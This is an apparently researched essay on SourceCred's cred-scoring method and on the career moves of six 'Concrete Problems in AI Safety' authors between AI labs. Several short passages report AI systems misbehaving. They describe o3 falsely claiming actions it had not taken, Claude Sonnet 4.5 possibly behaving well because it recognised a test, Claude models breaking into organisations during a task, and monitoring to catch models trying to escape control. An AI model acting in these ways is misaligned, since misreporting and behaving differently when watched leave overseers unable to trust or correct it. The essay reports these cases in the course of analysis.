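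Sharing out the grain requires a measure of each person's contribution. Mané wanted a score, called *cred*, that covered maintenance, community support and outreach as well as new features. Counting lines of code would reward long programs and ignore someone who answers beginners' questions. The score had to be transparent, fair and "robust to gaming", and let a project "distribute money without losing its soul".

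### How SourceCred calculates cred

Evan Miyazono's *SourceCred* (2020), published by Protocol Labs Research, explains the calculation. The software first collects records from the platforms a community uses, such as GitHub for code and Discourse and Discord for discussion. It turns these records into a graph whose nodes are contributions and contributors. Edges connect related nodes, so a forum post is linked to its author and to any post it replies to. Members can add work that leaves no automatic record, such as organising a meeting.

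The community then chooses two kinds of weights. A node's weight determines how much new cred it creates, and an edge's weight determines how much of a node's cred flows along it. A community that thinks writing a post deserves twice as much credit as being mentioned in one can give the authorship edge twice the weight of the mention edge.

The software spreads the cred with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, a page is important if other important pages link to it. In SourceCred, a contribution is valuable if other valuable contributions depend on it. New cred enters the graph from a special *seed* node, which sends it to other nodes in proportion to their weights. Each node returns a fixed fraction of its cred, α, to the seed and divides the rest among its outgoing edges. An edge with weight *w* therefore carries this share of its node's cred:

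(1 − α) × *w* / (sum of the weights of all the node's outgoing edges)

Suppose Ana writes a forum post explaining how to fix a bug, and Ben uses it to write the fix. The community gives Ben's code change a node weight of 10 and Ana's post a node weight of 0. The code change has an authorship edge to Ben with weight 2 and a reference edge to Ana's post with weight 1. The post's only edge leads to Ana. With α at 0.1, the code change returns 0.1 of its cred to the seed and sends 0.6 to Ben and 0.3 to the post. For simplicity, suppose Ana and Ben return everything they receive to the seed.

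| Node | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.00 | 1.00 to the code change |
| Code change | 1.00 | 0.10 to the seed, 0.60 to Ben, 0.30 to the post |
| Ana's post | 0.30 | 0.03 to the seed, 0.27 to Ana |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.60 to the seed |
| Ana | 0.27 | 0.27 to the seed |

Every node now sends out exactly as much cred as it receives, and this is the balance the software computes. In a real graph, cred can travel in loops, so the software has to solve for all the nodes at once. It writes the shares as a matrix and finds the distribution that the matrix leaves unchanged, called an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

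Finally, the software scales the results so that the contributors' scores add up to the total cred created, which is 10 here. It multiplies each node's score by that total and divides by the sum of the contributors' scores before scaling. Ben gets 0.60 × 10/0.87, or about 6.9, and Ana gets about 3.1. Ana earns cred from a post that created none, because Ben's work depended on it.

The result also depends heavily on the settings. If the community gives the reference edge the same weight as the authorship edge, Ana's score rises from 3.1 to 4.7. If it keeps the original weights but raises α to 0.5, her score falls to 2.0, because her cred passes through one more node than Ben's and loses half its value there. SourceCred leaves each community to decide which result is fair, because the mathematics can't settle that.

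The full version also gives every contributor an extra node for each week and lets some cred flow between neighbouring weeks, since people often start work well before they publish it.

### From scores to payments

People can't sell or give away cred, which works like a reputation, but they can trade grain. In March 2020 SourceCred was distributing 15,000 grain a week to its own contributors. It paid out 20% according to the cred each person had earned in the past week, which rewarded newcomers quickly. The other 80% went to people who had received less grain in total than their all-time cred justified.

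If Ana and Ben were the only contributors, Ben would receive about 10,300 grain in the first week and Ana about 4,700. If the community later decided that references should count as much as authorship, the software would recalculate the earlier scores too. Under the new scores, Ben should have received about 7,900 and Ana 7,100, so the slower payments would favour Ana until she caught up. Someone who did important work that nobody noticed for a year could be paid for it in the same way.

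Grain, SourceCred's token, had real value only if somebody wanted to buy it. Protocol Labs, Mané's employer, was an early buyer and supported the project by purchasing grain directly from contributors. Those purchases don't show that outside backers would have paid for open-source work through SourceCred.

### Could people game the scores?

The project admitted that members could earn cred without doing useful work. SourceCred's documentation, *How Cred Works*, gives the example of a community that creates cred for every forum post, which would give members a reason to write many worthless ones. In Ana and Ben's case, if each post created 1 cred, Ana could add ten empty posts and raise her share of the total from about 38% to 68% without helping anyone.

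SourceCred's first defence against cheating was to create cred when somebody reviewed a contribution, for example by liking a post or accepting a code change. A community could ignore likes on people's own posts, or count only those from trusted members. The second defence was to publish the algorithm, data and settings, so that other members could see what was happening and change the rules. Because the software recalculates old scores, cred gained by cheating would disappear after such a change.

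This is the same kind of failure as reward hacking, except that people are exploiting the measure. SourceCred had an advantage over the designers of CoastRunners, because the people a cheat harms can see the scores and have a reason to complain. But published rules, like Transluce's open tools, are easier to game. The software can take back cred, but once a cheat has sold their grain, it can only withhold later payments. The defence also depends on a community noticing the problem, agreeing on a remedy and knowing how to make the change.

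### The CredSperiment

SourceCred tested the system on its own contributors in a trial called the CredSperiment. Mané published the first weekly report, *CredSperiment Week 1*, on 24 September 2019. In it, they explained that the measure had to be robust enough to pay people "without incentivizing distorted behavior or hurting the project", and that testing was the only way to find out whether it was. Mané had published 33 weekly reports by May 2020, and the project's own account published the next one. In July 2020, Mané was preparing payments for a trial at MakerDAO, the organisation behind the cryptocurrency Dai.

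Two major contributors, LaLonde and Benton, give the fullest assessment in *PIG*, an undated proposal to improve the system. They write that SourceCred distributed more than $2 million to several communities between mid-2019 and 2022, largely automatically. They report that communities found the scores meaningful at first, and that people reliably became more active whenever the scores determined payments.

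That is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because paying for activity should increase activity whether or not the extra work is useful. LaLonde and Benton found that communities often became frustrated after the initial excitement. On Discord and Discourse, where people mostly talk, the scores could reward and amplify bad social dynamics, and some contributions earned more cred than most members thought they deserved. Many communities failed to correct the scores because they lacked the technical skill, changed the settings without getting the result they wanted, or couldn't agree on what to change.

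These failures matter more than the gaming itself, which the project had expected, because SourceCred relied on communities to repair their own scores and many could not. LaLonde and Benton's account of the project's faults is fairly credible because they wanted to revive it and so had a reason to present it favourably. They suggested, among other things, scoring only less controversial work, such as code on GitHub. That would probably make the scores more reliable, but it would give up much of Mané's original aim of rewarding the helpful work that code records miss.

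SourceCred eventually lost its funding and could no longer pay developers, although some communities kept using it. In February 2026 Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, described SourceCred as no longer actively maintained. Gitcoin also credited it with pioneering this kind of tool and influencing later ones, including Coordinape and Karma. The loss of funding doesn't prove that the method failed, but communities' trouble with the settings would have made it harder to attract new users.

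### QQL

Mané later worked with the artist Tyler Hobbs on QQL, a program that generates abstract images. Verse's gallery biography, *Tyler Hobbs & Dandelion Wist Mané*, describes Mané as a software engineer, generative artist and dancer. Anyone can use QQL for free, choosing some colours and patterns and leaving the rest to chance. Holders of 999 digital passes choose the 999 images that will make up the official collection.

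In *QQL*, Hobbs (2024) explains that each image comes from a short code containing the digital address of the person who found it. Nobody else can claim to have discovered that image, even if its finder sells it. Buyers must add an image to the official collection as soon as they buy it, which prevents them from holding it in the hope of a higher price. Hobbs dates the passes to September 2021, but he and Mané celebrated QQL's first anniversary in 2023, so it more likely began in September 2022. For that anniversary, they used some passes they had kept to add seven images that community members had found.

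## The six careers compared

Between June 2016 and December 2026, the six authors made 17 moves, counting every change of employer and every new post taken alongside an existing one. For each move, the table gives the reason somebody stated at the time or, if nobody did, the reason from an early account given afterwards.

| Author | Date | From | To | Reason given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
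| Amodei | July 2016 | Google | OpenAI | To test the paper's agenda in experiments | Amodei, a month later |
| Christiano | 2017 | Berkeley (doctorate) | OpenAI | None known | – |
| Mané | 2017 or 2018 | Google | Protocol Labs | None known | – |
| Olah | 2018 or early 2019 | Google | OpenAI | To build a group around his own approach | Olah, in 2021 |
| Steinhardt | 2018 | Stanford (doctorate) | Open Philanthropy | To see how a funder works | Steinhardt, in 2021 |
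| Steinhardt | 2019 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | None known | – |
| Steinhardt | Autumn 2019 | OpenAI | Berkeley | None stated directly | – |
| Amodei | December 2020 | OpenAI | Anthropic | More research, less product development | OpenAI |
| Olah | December 2020 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Access to large models | Olah, in 2021 |
| Christiano | January 2021 | OpenAI | ARC | To return to theory | Christiano, three months later |
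| Mané | About 2022 | SourceCred | QQL | None known | – |
| Christiano | 2023 | ARC (kept) | Anthropic's trust | None known | – |
| Christiano | April 2024 | ARC | US AI Safety Institute | None known | – |
| Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | To concentrate on alignment and hands-on research | Schulman |
| Steinhardt | October 2024 | Berkeley (kept) | Transluce | Companies should not be the main judges of their own systems | Steinhardt and his co-founder |
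| Schulman | February 2025 | Anthropic | Thinking Machines | A "compelling" opportunity | Schulman |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Government (kept) | OpenAI Foundation's board | Risk of losing control of AI soon | Christiano |

Seven of the moves have no known reason. For six others, the author gave a reason within about three months of the move, although Schulman's remark about an opportunity explains very little. Three reasons come from interviews in 2021. Amodei's departure from OpenAI is the only move explained by an employer, and he later said he had stopped trusting the company's leaders. Unnamed sources revealed where Schulman was going in 2025 but not why.

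### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google but no longer do. Amodei left a month after the paper appeared, Mané had left by October 2018, and Olah had left by March 2019. A researcher who chose a post at Cambridge remarked in *AI x-risk reduction* that nobody seemed to be going to Google. If that was right, other people with similar interests were not replacing them.

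All six except Mané worked at OpenAI. Steinhardt's time there is the least obvious because, as he told Imbue, he stayed for only six months.

Five of the six probably overlapped at OpenAI in the spring and summer of 2019. Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Schulman were there then, and Steinhardt most likely was too. He wrote on his Stanford page, *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)*, that he would join Berkeley in autumn 2019 and work at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI in the meantime, and OpenAI came second. By February 2021, Schulman was the only one of the five still at OpenAI. He stayed about eight years and eight months in all, compared with four and a half years for Amodei, between three and four for Christiano and about two for Olah.

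No author works for OpenAI today, though Christiano helps supervise it. He is the only one of the five to have returned in any role. Some of Schulman's colleagues have gone back as employees. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) described several key staff leaving Thinking Machines for OpenAI in a single week.

Amodei and Olah have worked at Anthropic since it began almost six years ago, and Schulman worked there for six months. Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic but never an employee. Outside these three companies, the longest stay is Steinhardt's seven years at Berkeley. Christiano worked full time at ARC for three years, and he had worked in government for almost two and a half years when he joined OpenAI's board. Schulman has been at Thinking Machines for nearly two years.

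### What the institutions offered

Olah's work is the best argument for access to the strongest models. He says he could not have studied CLIP without that access, and the same is true of Claude. But his best-known work at OpenAI used InceptionV1, which he could have studied almost anywhere.

How much an outsider loses by not having a model's weights depends on the method. When Transluce launched, its tools covered models from a small Llama to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reader asked how this could work when the weights of the last two were secret. Describing a model's neurons requires its weights, but searching for bad behaviour only requires sending the model questions, as Transluce's AI agent did with GPT-4o.

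The same companies usually have both computing power and access. Amodei could not have trained a successor to GPT-3 at a university. Steinhardt did choose a university, but he told Imbue that the work that had influenced him most was GPT-3 and the scaling laws, both of which Amodei had helped produce at OpenAI.

Yet less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, and an academic could afford them. OpenAI still made the breakthrough, in 2018, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why academics didn't get there first, though it does explain why they can't easily catch up. By November 2025, according to Built In, Thinking Machines was reportedly seeking another $5 billion, about 450 times what Transluce hoped to raise for a year's work.

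Companies have restricted the publication of methods less than one might expect. Google encouraged the six to publish the 2016 paper. Lightspeed, an investor in Schulman's company, Thinking Machines, describes it as "committed to open science through publications and code releases". Lightspeed has an interest in praising the company, but the company did publish his study of cheaper fine-tuning. Companies are more guarded about particular models, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. Researchers who leave companies aren't necessarily freer to publish. The government centre that employs Christiano has no product to protect, but it stopped publishing its research altogether.

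Steinhardt's career is the clearest example of independence from the developer. Transluce, which had no stake in o3's sales, reported that the model claimed to have taken actions it had not. The best counterexample is Anthropic, which published its own researchers' awkward finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

Christiano's independence is also in dispute because critics say AI companies are hiring officials one after another to influence regulation, as Financial News reported in *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). The article incorrectly described him as the former head of the testing agency; he had been its head of AI safety. His promise to stay out of OpenAI matters in his government job addresses part of the criticism, but it cannot prevent other officials from noticing that a company they test may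 later offer them a job.

Amodei has the most authority over a release. He could announce that Anthropic would delay training its next model, while Christiano, at ARC and in government, could only test models that companies chose to share. Christiano now has some of that authority through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say over new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

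In 2024, Schulman gave up a seat on the same committee to do research himself, which suggests that not every safety researcher wanted authority most. The committee could only make recommendations then, so he gave up less authority than Christiano has now.

Amodei's position gives him all of these except independence. Steinhardt has independence and freedom to publish, but he has to ask companies or donors for most of the rest.

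### Who took up the five problems

| Problem | Authors who pursued it, and where | Systems they studied |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Amodei at OpenAI; Steinhardt at Berkeley | Simulated robots; text adventure games |
| Reward hacking | Amodei and Schulman at OpenAI; Steinhardt at Berkeley | Video games and simulations; language models |
| Scalable oversight | Christiano at OpenAI and ARC; Amodei at OpenAI; Steinhardt at Transluce | Games and simulated robots; language models |
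| Safe exploration | Amodei at OpenAI | Simulated robots |
| Distributional shift | Steinhardt at Stanford and Berkeley; Schulman at OpenAI | Classifiers; video games |

Some of the authors had been working on their problems before the paper appeared. Amodei and colleagues note that their discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay by one of the six, evidently Christiano, since it comes from his blog. Their suggested approaches include training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions where the real reward is missing. Christiano's team did this with human feedback a year later.

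The section on distributional shift likewise covers a subject of Steinhardt's, *unsupervised risk estimation*, which means estimating how often a model is wrong on new data without knowing the right answers. Steinhardt lists a 2016 paper on it with his supervisor, Percy Liang. This sounds impossible, but it can work if several predictors make their mistakes independently. Suppose three of them answer yes-or-no questions, each with the same unknown accuracy *a*, and are equally reliable whether the right answer is yes or no. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

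agreement rate = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the accuracy *a* must be 90% or 10%, and it is 90% if the predictors do better than chance. With three predictors, a similar calculation works even if their accuracies differ. Neither calculation requires labeling new examples. But if the predictors tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

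Schulman also worked on distributional shift. His 2019 paper with others at OpenAI, "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", tested how well agents trained on some levels of a video game played levels they had not seen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this paper.

Olah worked on transparency, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered only as a related topic. He wrote or co-wrote two of the four works it cited on the subject. Mané doesn't appear to have pursued any of the paper's five problems.

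### What happened to side effects and safe exploration

None of the six stayed with either problem, but they did not drop both immediately. In 2019 Amodei published "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" with Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam. They built a set of simulated rooms in which robots had to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Some of the hazards were vases, so the benchmark also covered the 2016 paper's example of a side effect.

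The researchers kept harm separate from reward. An agent had to collect as much reward, *R*, as possible while its expected cost, *C*, stayed below a limit, *d*. One standard way to train such an agent is to maximise:

*R* − λ(*C* − *d*)

Here λ is the size of the penalty for causing harm. Training raises λ when the agent exceeds the harm limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit, so the designer can set the acceptable amount of harm without guessing what penalty will achieve it. The benchmark also measured harm throughout training, because an agent that ends up careful may have caused a lot of harm while it learned.

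Steinhardt came closest to continuing the work on side effects. Schmidt Sciences includes "unintended consequences", the 2021 list's name for the problem, among his research subjects. In "What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?" (2021), he, Hendrycks and others labelled harmful actions in 25 text adventure games, which normally award points for progress regardless of what the player destroys. They used a language model's moral judgements to steer agents away from harm, with little or no loss of points. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the more direct approach of building agents that prefer easily reversible actions, but none of the six made this a main line of research.

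The 2016 paper suggests one reason why the two problems faded. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their problems only make sense for reinforcement learning. A cleaning robot has to try things in a room full of objects it might break. A language model in the first stage of its training predicts text that people have already written, so it has nothing to explore and no surroundings to damage. Reward hacking and scalable oversight were easy to apply to language models, since a model's answers can please a judge without being true.

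The authors also had reasons to work with language models. Amodei thought earlier systems were too weak to show the failures that worried him, and Christiano had always planned to extend human feedback to language. Steinhardt's publications show how completely the subject changed. His Stanford page has several papers on corrupted data and none on large language models, while his ML Anthology page, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, lists recent papers on translating a model's internal activations into ordinary language and on using AI agents to search for a model's bad behaviour.

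The older problems still mattered for work on physical systems. Both of Raji and Dobbe's examples of unsafe exploration involved cars. The two problems now also apply to language models, because developers train these models to act on computers. Like the imaginary robot, the Claude models that broke into three organisations in 2026 were carrying out a task in surroundings they could damage.

### What the authors disagreed about

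In their own statements, the authors connect only four of their moves with a disagreement, and those four do not concern the same question. There is little basis, then, for reading every move as a judgment about where safety research belongs.

Christiano left for ARC because he wanted to do theory. He still recommended his old team's applied work to others, so his move reflected a preference about his own work more than a disagreement about what the field should do.

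By his later account, Amodei left in 2020 because he distrusted particular people, a problem that a new company with different leaders could solve. Steinhardt's decision to found Transluce was also about trust, but he and his co-founder objected to a conflict of interest that exists no matter who runs a company. Anthropic has this conflict too, because it sells the models whose safety it judges.

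Olah and Amodei left OpenAI in the same month to co-found Anthropic, but they gave different reasons. Olah joined Anthropic because he believed safety research had to stay close to the frontier. Amodei shared this belief but gave distrust as his reason for leaving OpenAI. Steinhardt and his co-founder instead planned to start with public models and work toward the frontier.

Some of the other moves do not appear to have been disagreements, judging by what the person said or when they decided. Schulman left OpenAI three months after the head of another safety team had resigned in protest, but he denied that the company had failed to support alignment research. Steinhardt had announced his job at Berkeley before he started his six months at OpenAI, so his time there did not lead him to choose a university.

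Mané's public record contains no position to classify. Their GitHub profile features TensorFlow, TensorBoard, SourceCred and a charting library, and Protocol Labs Research lists their expertise as economics, philosophy, finance and open source. Christiano's return to OpenAI is the hardest to classify. He believes the industry is taking unacceptable risks, which is a reason to distrust its companies, but he responded by joining the board that controls OpenAI.

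## Other explanations, and how far six people represent the field

A career record doesn't show what someone believed. A safety researcher may join a company for the useful work they can do there, the pay, the friends who already work there, the computing power, or the chance to run something. People often have several of these motives, but each would leave a different pattern in the record if it were the main one.

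### Pay

If pay had been the main cause, the authors would mostly have moved to whoever paid best and avoided universities, charities and government. They would also have tended to leave just after their shares *vested* (became theirs to keep).

Christiano and Steinhardt don't fit this pattern, since both could almost certainly have earned far more at a frontier developer than in the jobs they took after leaving OpenAI.

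Amodei and Olah did become rich. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). But nobody could have counted on that in December 2020, when they left a company with a product on sale for one that did not yet exist. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is to their credit, but it is weak evidence about why they left five years earlier.

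Pay is hardest to rule out as a motive for Schulman. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Schulman stayed about six months and then joined a start-up around its launch, when staff usually receive the largest stakes. The vesting terms may have been different in 2024, and neither company has published what it offered him.

### Colleagues

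When people follow colleagues, they leave in groups and work with the same people again at the next employer, and much of the record fits this pattern. Amodei and Olah were friends before either worked at Google, and they have since worked at the same three companies. Christiano left OpenAI within weeks of them and admitted that other people's departures had affected his timing. Schulman went to Anthropic about ten weeks after Leike did, and then to a company run by Murati, his former colleague at OpenAI.

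The explanation works less well where the authors chose differently. Christiano set up on his own just as many of his colleagues were starting Anthropic. Steinhardt went to Berkeley while four of his coauthors were at OpenAI.

Colleagues can also affect what a researcher believes. On 1 December 2026 Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published an open letter to his former colleagues. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relays a Business Insider report, he recalled calling the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, and now thought he had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman. If he is right, some people at Anthropic may sincerely believe that safety work belongs there partly because everyone around them believes it, and asking them for their reasons would not reveal this.

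### Computing power

The authors often moved to places with less computing power, which suggests that they weren't seeking it for its own sake. Google had far more than OpenAI in 2016, when Amodei left. OpenAI, with a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, had far more than Anthropic did at its founding. Schulman left a frontier developer for a start-up, and Christiano left one for a nonprofit that trained no large models. The clearest moves toward more computing power were Christiano's and Steinhardt's, from their doctorates to OpenAI, and Steinhardt left after six months.

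Some of the six may have wanted a say in how an organisation used its computers. Leike complained in 2024 that his safety team struggled to get computing power at a company that had plenty. A smaller organisation can be better for safety research if the research doesn't have to compete with products for it.

### Founding and leading

All six helped to start an organisation or a project, which fits the explanation that they mainly wanted to found or lead an organisation. Of the four explanations, only this one fits Mané's career well.

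But Christiano and Schulman each gave up some authority at OpenAI to return to research, which such people would not be expected to do. They seem to have cared more about choosing their own work than about being in charge of other people.

Someone might also start an organisation because they believed existing ones could not do the work properly, so the founding of Anthropic, ARC and Transluce fits both explanations. It is stronger evidence of what the founders thought was missing elsewhere than of whether they expected the new organisation to succeed.

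### What departing staff were allowed to say

Most of the reasons people give for leaving a job are public and polite, because they may want a reference or still own shares in the company. At OpenAI, a contract also discouraged people who left from criticizing the company.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

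Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that July that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

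According to a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's terms date back to at least 2017. If that is right, they were in use when Steinhardt, Amodei, Olah and Christiano left, though it isn't clear which of the four signed. The lack of complaints in their early accounts is therefore weak evidence. Christiano's recommendation of OpenAI in 2021 is stronger evidence, because no contract required him to praise the company. Schulman's denial that OpenAI had neglected alignment came more than two months after the company dropped the terms, so the terms probably do not explain his denial.

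Dropping the terms did not end disputes over why people left. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they believed they were fired for their advocacy, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

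### How typical are the six?

Olah had looked for credible authors at several institutions, so the six were not a random sample. They entered the field when OpenAI's safety team had three or four people, and by 2020 most of them were well known enough to raise money or choose where to work. None worked at DeepMind, one of the three leading developers, although Google Brain merged with it in 2023.

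Their moves into companies were ordinary for the time. In "The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research" (Science, 2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Four of the six have doctorates, and only Steinhardt settled at a university, so they are close to that average. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), who tracked individual careers through the affiliations on research papers, found that deep learning specialists and researchers whose work was cited more were more likely to leave universities for companies. Both descriptions, which are unrelated to safety, fit several of the six.

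The move from OpenAI to Anthropic was common too. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. These figures cover engineers of all kinds, not specifically safety researchers. A young, fast-growing company will also hire many people from older competitors and have few long-time employees to lose, whatever anyone thinks about safety.

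The best-known figure for safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that about 16 were left. He thought those who left had given up one by one, without coordinating. This was the estimate of one former employee who had himself left in April, and he counted Schulman among the departures despite Schulman's denial.

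OpenAI was also losing other people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported that Schulman's exit left three of the 11 founders at the company, and that its head of consumer products had left too. Because product managers were leaving at the same time, we can't attribute every safety researcher's departure to concerns about safety.

It is harder to find out where safety researchers work now. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese tried to count them organisation by organisation and arrived at about 600 people in technical safety and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. Several of his numbers are estimates because companies don't publish the size of their safety teams. Even so, the 2016 paper's six authors are now a tiny part of the field, and newcomers can choose among dozens of organisations that did not exist when the six were deciding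 where to go.

In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at these companies. They chose to sign and were not all safety researchers, so the letter cannot show what a typical employee believes. Still, it shows that many people stay at companies they think are moving too fast, which their employment records would not reveal.

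### Whether to take the job

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether they should work at frontier developers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has published views on both sides. In 2022 it published a collection of anonymous answers to the question of whether people worried about AI should take jobs that make it more capable. Some contributors valued the skills and influence such jobs bring, while others thought the work would mostly hasten the danger.

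Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a strong case for working inside an AI company in "Ten people on the inside" (January 2025). He asked what could be done at a company that didn't take the risk seriously but employed about ten people who did. They would have little authority and few resources, but they would know the company's systems. They could add safeguards that required so little of the company that nobody would bother to object, such as software that watches what AI agents do. If they caught a model trying to escape control, they could also show the evidence to others. This argument is more robust than the usual claim that a good employee will improve the culture, because it doesn't depend on trusting the company's leaders.

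Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours in July 2024 to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that the company had broken its promise of computing power to its safety team and hidden the terms of its exit agreements, so newcomers should not expect it to deal with them honestly. 80,000 Hours kept listing the OpenAI jobs it was confident were about safety and left out the ones it doubted. That rule is sensible for a job board, but it doesn't address Arnold's worry that a real safety job may achieve little if managers ignore the results.

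David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 supports that worry. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches, so he had more influence than Shlegeris's ten people would have. Yet he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Joshua Achiam, the former intern with the trophy, replied from inside OpenAI that the core of the criticism was "substantial and correct".

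People who left Anthropic have made similar complaints. Mrinank Sharma led its safeguards research until February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him saying that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He praised its research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, but thought its distrust of competitors gave it a constant reason to keep developing more capable AI.

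In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this works because companies fear they will struggle to keep and hire talented people if employees decide the companies are "the bad guys". On this view, companies take the objections of those who stay more seriously because others have left. The threat of quitting is weaker, though, when leaving would cost an employee a fortune.

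Wiblin's example is a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would have overridden many state laws. After fierce public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states, though Wiblin thought the changes were too small. Because the company had worked in private, most employees probably had little chance to object until outsiders did. The episode is better evidence that public pressure can influence Anthropic than that employees can do so quietly from inside.

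### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. A list of careers like the one for the six authors would record a move to Anthropic for safety, but four months after that move he announced that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

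Coxon objected to the race itself, not to any hidden scandal at Anthropic. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, relays an interview in which Coxon called the company "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly, and that a company under that pressure eventually cuts corners. This objection counts against Amodei's case for building at the frontier even if Anthropic behaves as well as Amodei says.

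Several people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

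The replies also contained a reason to stay. In a thread archived by The Code, an Anthropic safety researcher hopes that the work "will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes". The wording matches what Nolan attributes to Marks. The researcher adds that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align current systems. Somebody who believes this needs access to the next model, and resigning would leave the work to people who may be less worried.

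Coxon and the people who answered him mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed a good deal about what one employee should do about it. The difference may come partly from their jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so by quitting he stopped contributing to what he feared. A safety researcher who quits takes away some of the protection, so Coxon's example can't settle what people like Marks should do.

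According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei, too, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development did not include halting training.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that anger over data centres had made the public more willing to listen, and that a claim seems more plausible as it becomes popular, whether or not it is true. The number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. Nor is it evidence that resignations like his are common, because people who stay in their jobs rarely make the news.

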